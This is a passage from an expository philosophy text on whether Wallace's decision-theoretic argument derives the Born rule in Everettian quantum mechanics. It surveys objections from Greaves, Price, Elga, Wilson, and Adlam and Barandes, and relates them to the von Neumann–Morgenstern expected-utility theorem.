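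This makes p a measure of concern from the start, as Adlam suggested for purely self-locating credences. But Greaves doesn't think the theorem forces anyone to care in this way. The version of the proof she discusses assumes that the agent doesn't care how a measuring device works, as long as it measures the right thing. Two devices that measure the same thing can produce different numbers of branches, so the assumption begs the question against someone who cares about the number. Wallace's later proof derives the assumption, but its premises include branching indifference, which the same person would reject.

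Greaves therefore treats the Born rule as close to a basic principle of rationality, supported mainly by the lack of a workable rival. She compares it to self-interest. If my future self is only someone with the right causal and structural links to me, no further argument shows that I must care about that person, but it isn't foolish to do so.

### Caring how the branches compare

If all the branches exist, an agent may care how her successors on different branches fare relative to one another. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that she can therefore rationally depart from the Born rule. She might, out of fairness, refuse to let one successor suffer badly for the sake of the rest.

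Wallace replies that she can express much of this concern by giving terrible outcomes very low utilities. If she would refuse the trade no matter how small the suffering successor's weight is, she violates continuity, as does the person who would not accept any risk of death for ten dollars.

Elga proposed a harder case in a seminar. A student prefers physics to history, but would most like one future self to study physics and another to study history, so she ranks the mixture above both of its parts, as with the two vaccines. Wallace asks what would stop the self who got history from switching to physics. If she would switch, the student's plans conflict with those of her future selves. If she wouldn't, "history after the split" is a different and better prize than plain history, and expected utility can accommodate her preference.

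The second half of this reply keeps the theorem but weakens it. A student who wants variety has no reason to switch, since switching would destroy the variety. Her prize therefore has to include what happens on the other branch, just as Al's prize had to include the other man's vaccine. Wallace accepts that decision theory could not start if every prize depended on its circumstances in this way, but points out that this problem is not specific to branching. The blog post *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* argues that people can care even about branches on which they don't exist.

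Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, proposes counting each branch as a separate possible world, with only our own branch actual from our point of view. The other branches are then ways things might have been, and an agent who cares only about what is actual has no reason to compare them with her own. The branches would be mutually exclusive alternatives, like the outcomes of an ordinary lottery. But Wilson grants that the physics doesn't require this description, so the exclusivity comes from a choice about what to call a possible world.

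### Whether the symmetry assumes what it should prove

Adlam and Barandes argue that no derivation of this kind can work because nothing selects one branch, which is much the same reason Adlam gave in Al's case. The symmetry of a round dartboard doesn't make all its parts equally likely to be hit, because that depends on how people throw. Quantum branching has nothing like a throw, so there is no selection process whose symmetry could matter.

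Wallace regards the same fact as an advantage, because nothing breaks the symmetry between the results when they all occur. A real die lands on only one face, so something in its initial conditions must break the symmetry, and we then need a probability for those conditions.

Adlam and Barandes argue well against reading the symmetry as a forecast. Their case may not refute the equal-amplitude step in Wallace's proof, because that step involves no forecast. It requires only that the agent not rank a physical state above itself, once she has granted that erasing the records makes no difference to her.

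They also ask why anyone should obey the premises. We would normally answer that a rational plan is more likely to succeed, but we can't say that before we have probabilities. Some branches contain people who always do the opposite of what good sense recommends and prosper anyway. In defence of the premises, Wallace argues that an agent whose future selves constantly oppose her plans cannot carry out any plan. His argument supports requiring some consistency over time, though not obviously enough to rule out the student who wants variety.

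Price finds a related assumption in an earlier version of Wallace's proof, which begins by ranking results as more or less likely. If every result is certain to happen, they are all equally likely in the ordinary sense, so the ranking must already represent something else. David Papineau had suggested that Everettians may stipulate that the weights guide choice, since nobody has justified acting on known chances in a single world either. Price answers that probability is a tool for deciding under uncertainty, so using it in a single world needs no special justification. He adds that Everettians must first explain what takes the place of uncertainty.

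The proof may also be circular in how it separates the branches. Decoherence leaves a little interference between them, which physicists usually ignore because its amplitude is tiny. If small amplitudes are negligible only because the Born rule makes them improbable, the proof assumes its conclusion when it treats the branches as separate. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, raises this worry among others and denies that the theorem makes the Born rule rationally binding. *Incoherent?* (2025) grants that the reasoning would be circular if decision theory were the only reason to neglect small amplitudes. Sebens and Carroll treat the existence of branches as a separate problem and assume that others can solve it.

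Two papers avoid deriving probability from preferences. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) proves that squared amplitudes are the only possible weights under explicit conditions on how weights behave when we divide records more finely. It does not say that anyone should use them as credences. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) addresses what the weights mean. It postulates that each weight is the objective probability that a particular record will be local to a future observer. Adlam and Barandes reject postulates of this kind because branches and observers are not among the theory's basic ingredients, so a basic law cannot refer to them.

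### What this means for the VNM assumption

Applying the theorem to Al shows that it depends on more than indifference. Suppose he regards copying as Wallace's agent regards branching, and doesn't mind if the researchers copy a man together with his prize. Start with two men, one of whom has a ticket. Copying the man with the ticket gives two men with tickets and one without. Copying the other man gives one with a ticket and two without. Al must rank both results equal to the start, and so equal to each other. But giving a ticket to one of the two men without tickets turns the second result into the first. That man would like this and nobody would mind, so Al must also prefer the first result, which contradicts ranking the two equally.

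Quantum branching avoids this contradiction because a split divides a branch's weight among the resulting branches. If the winning and losing branches each have weight 1/2, the branches with tickets still have a total weight of 1/2 after either one splits. Giving a ticket to half of the losing branch raises that total to 3/4. Wallace's premises are consistent because the physics already contains a quantity that splitting conserves, whereas Al's duplication has no such quantity.

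If the theorem succeeds, an agent facing a quantum measurement doesn't need to be given a probability p. The physics supplies the branch weights, and her preferences give them the role that probabilities have in a VNM lottery, even though all the outcomes occur. This would hold only for agents who can value what happens on each branch independently of the others, and it would not give Al a probability of being the original.

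If the derivation from indifference fails, the VNM theorem is unaffected, because its proof does not depend on where p comes from. An Everettian could still adopt the branch weights as a basic guide to choice, assuming her probabilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. If her preferences among weighted branches obeyed the axioms, she would maximise expected utility.
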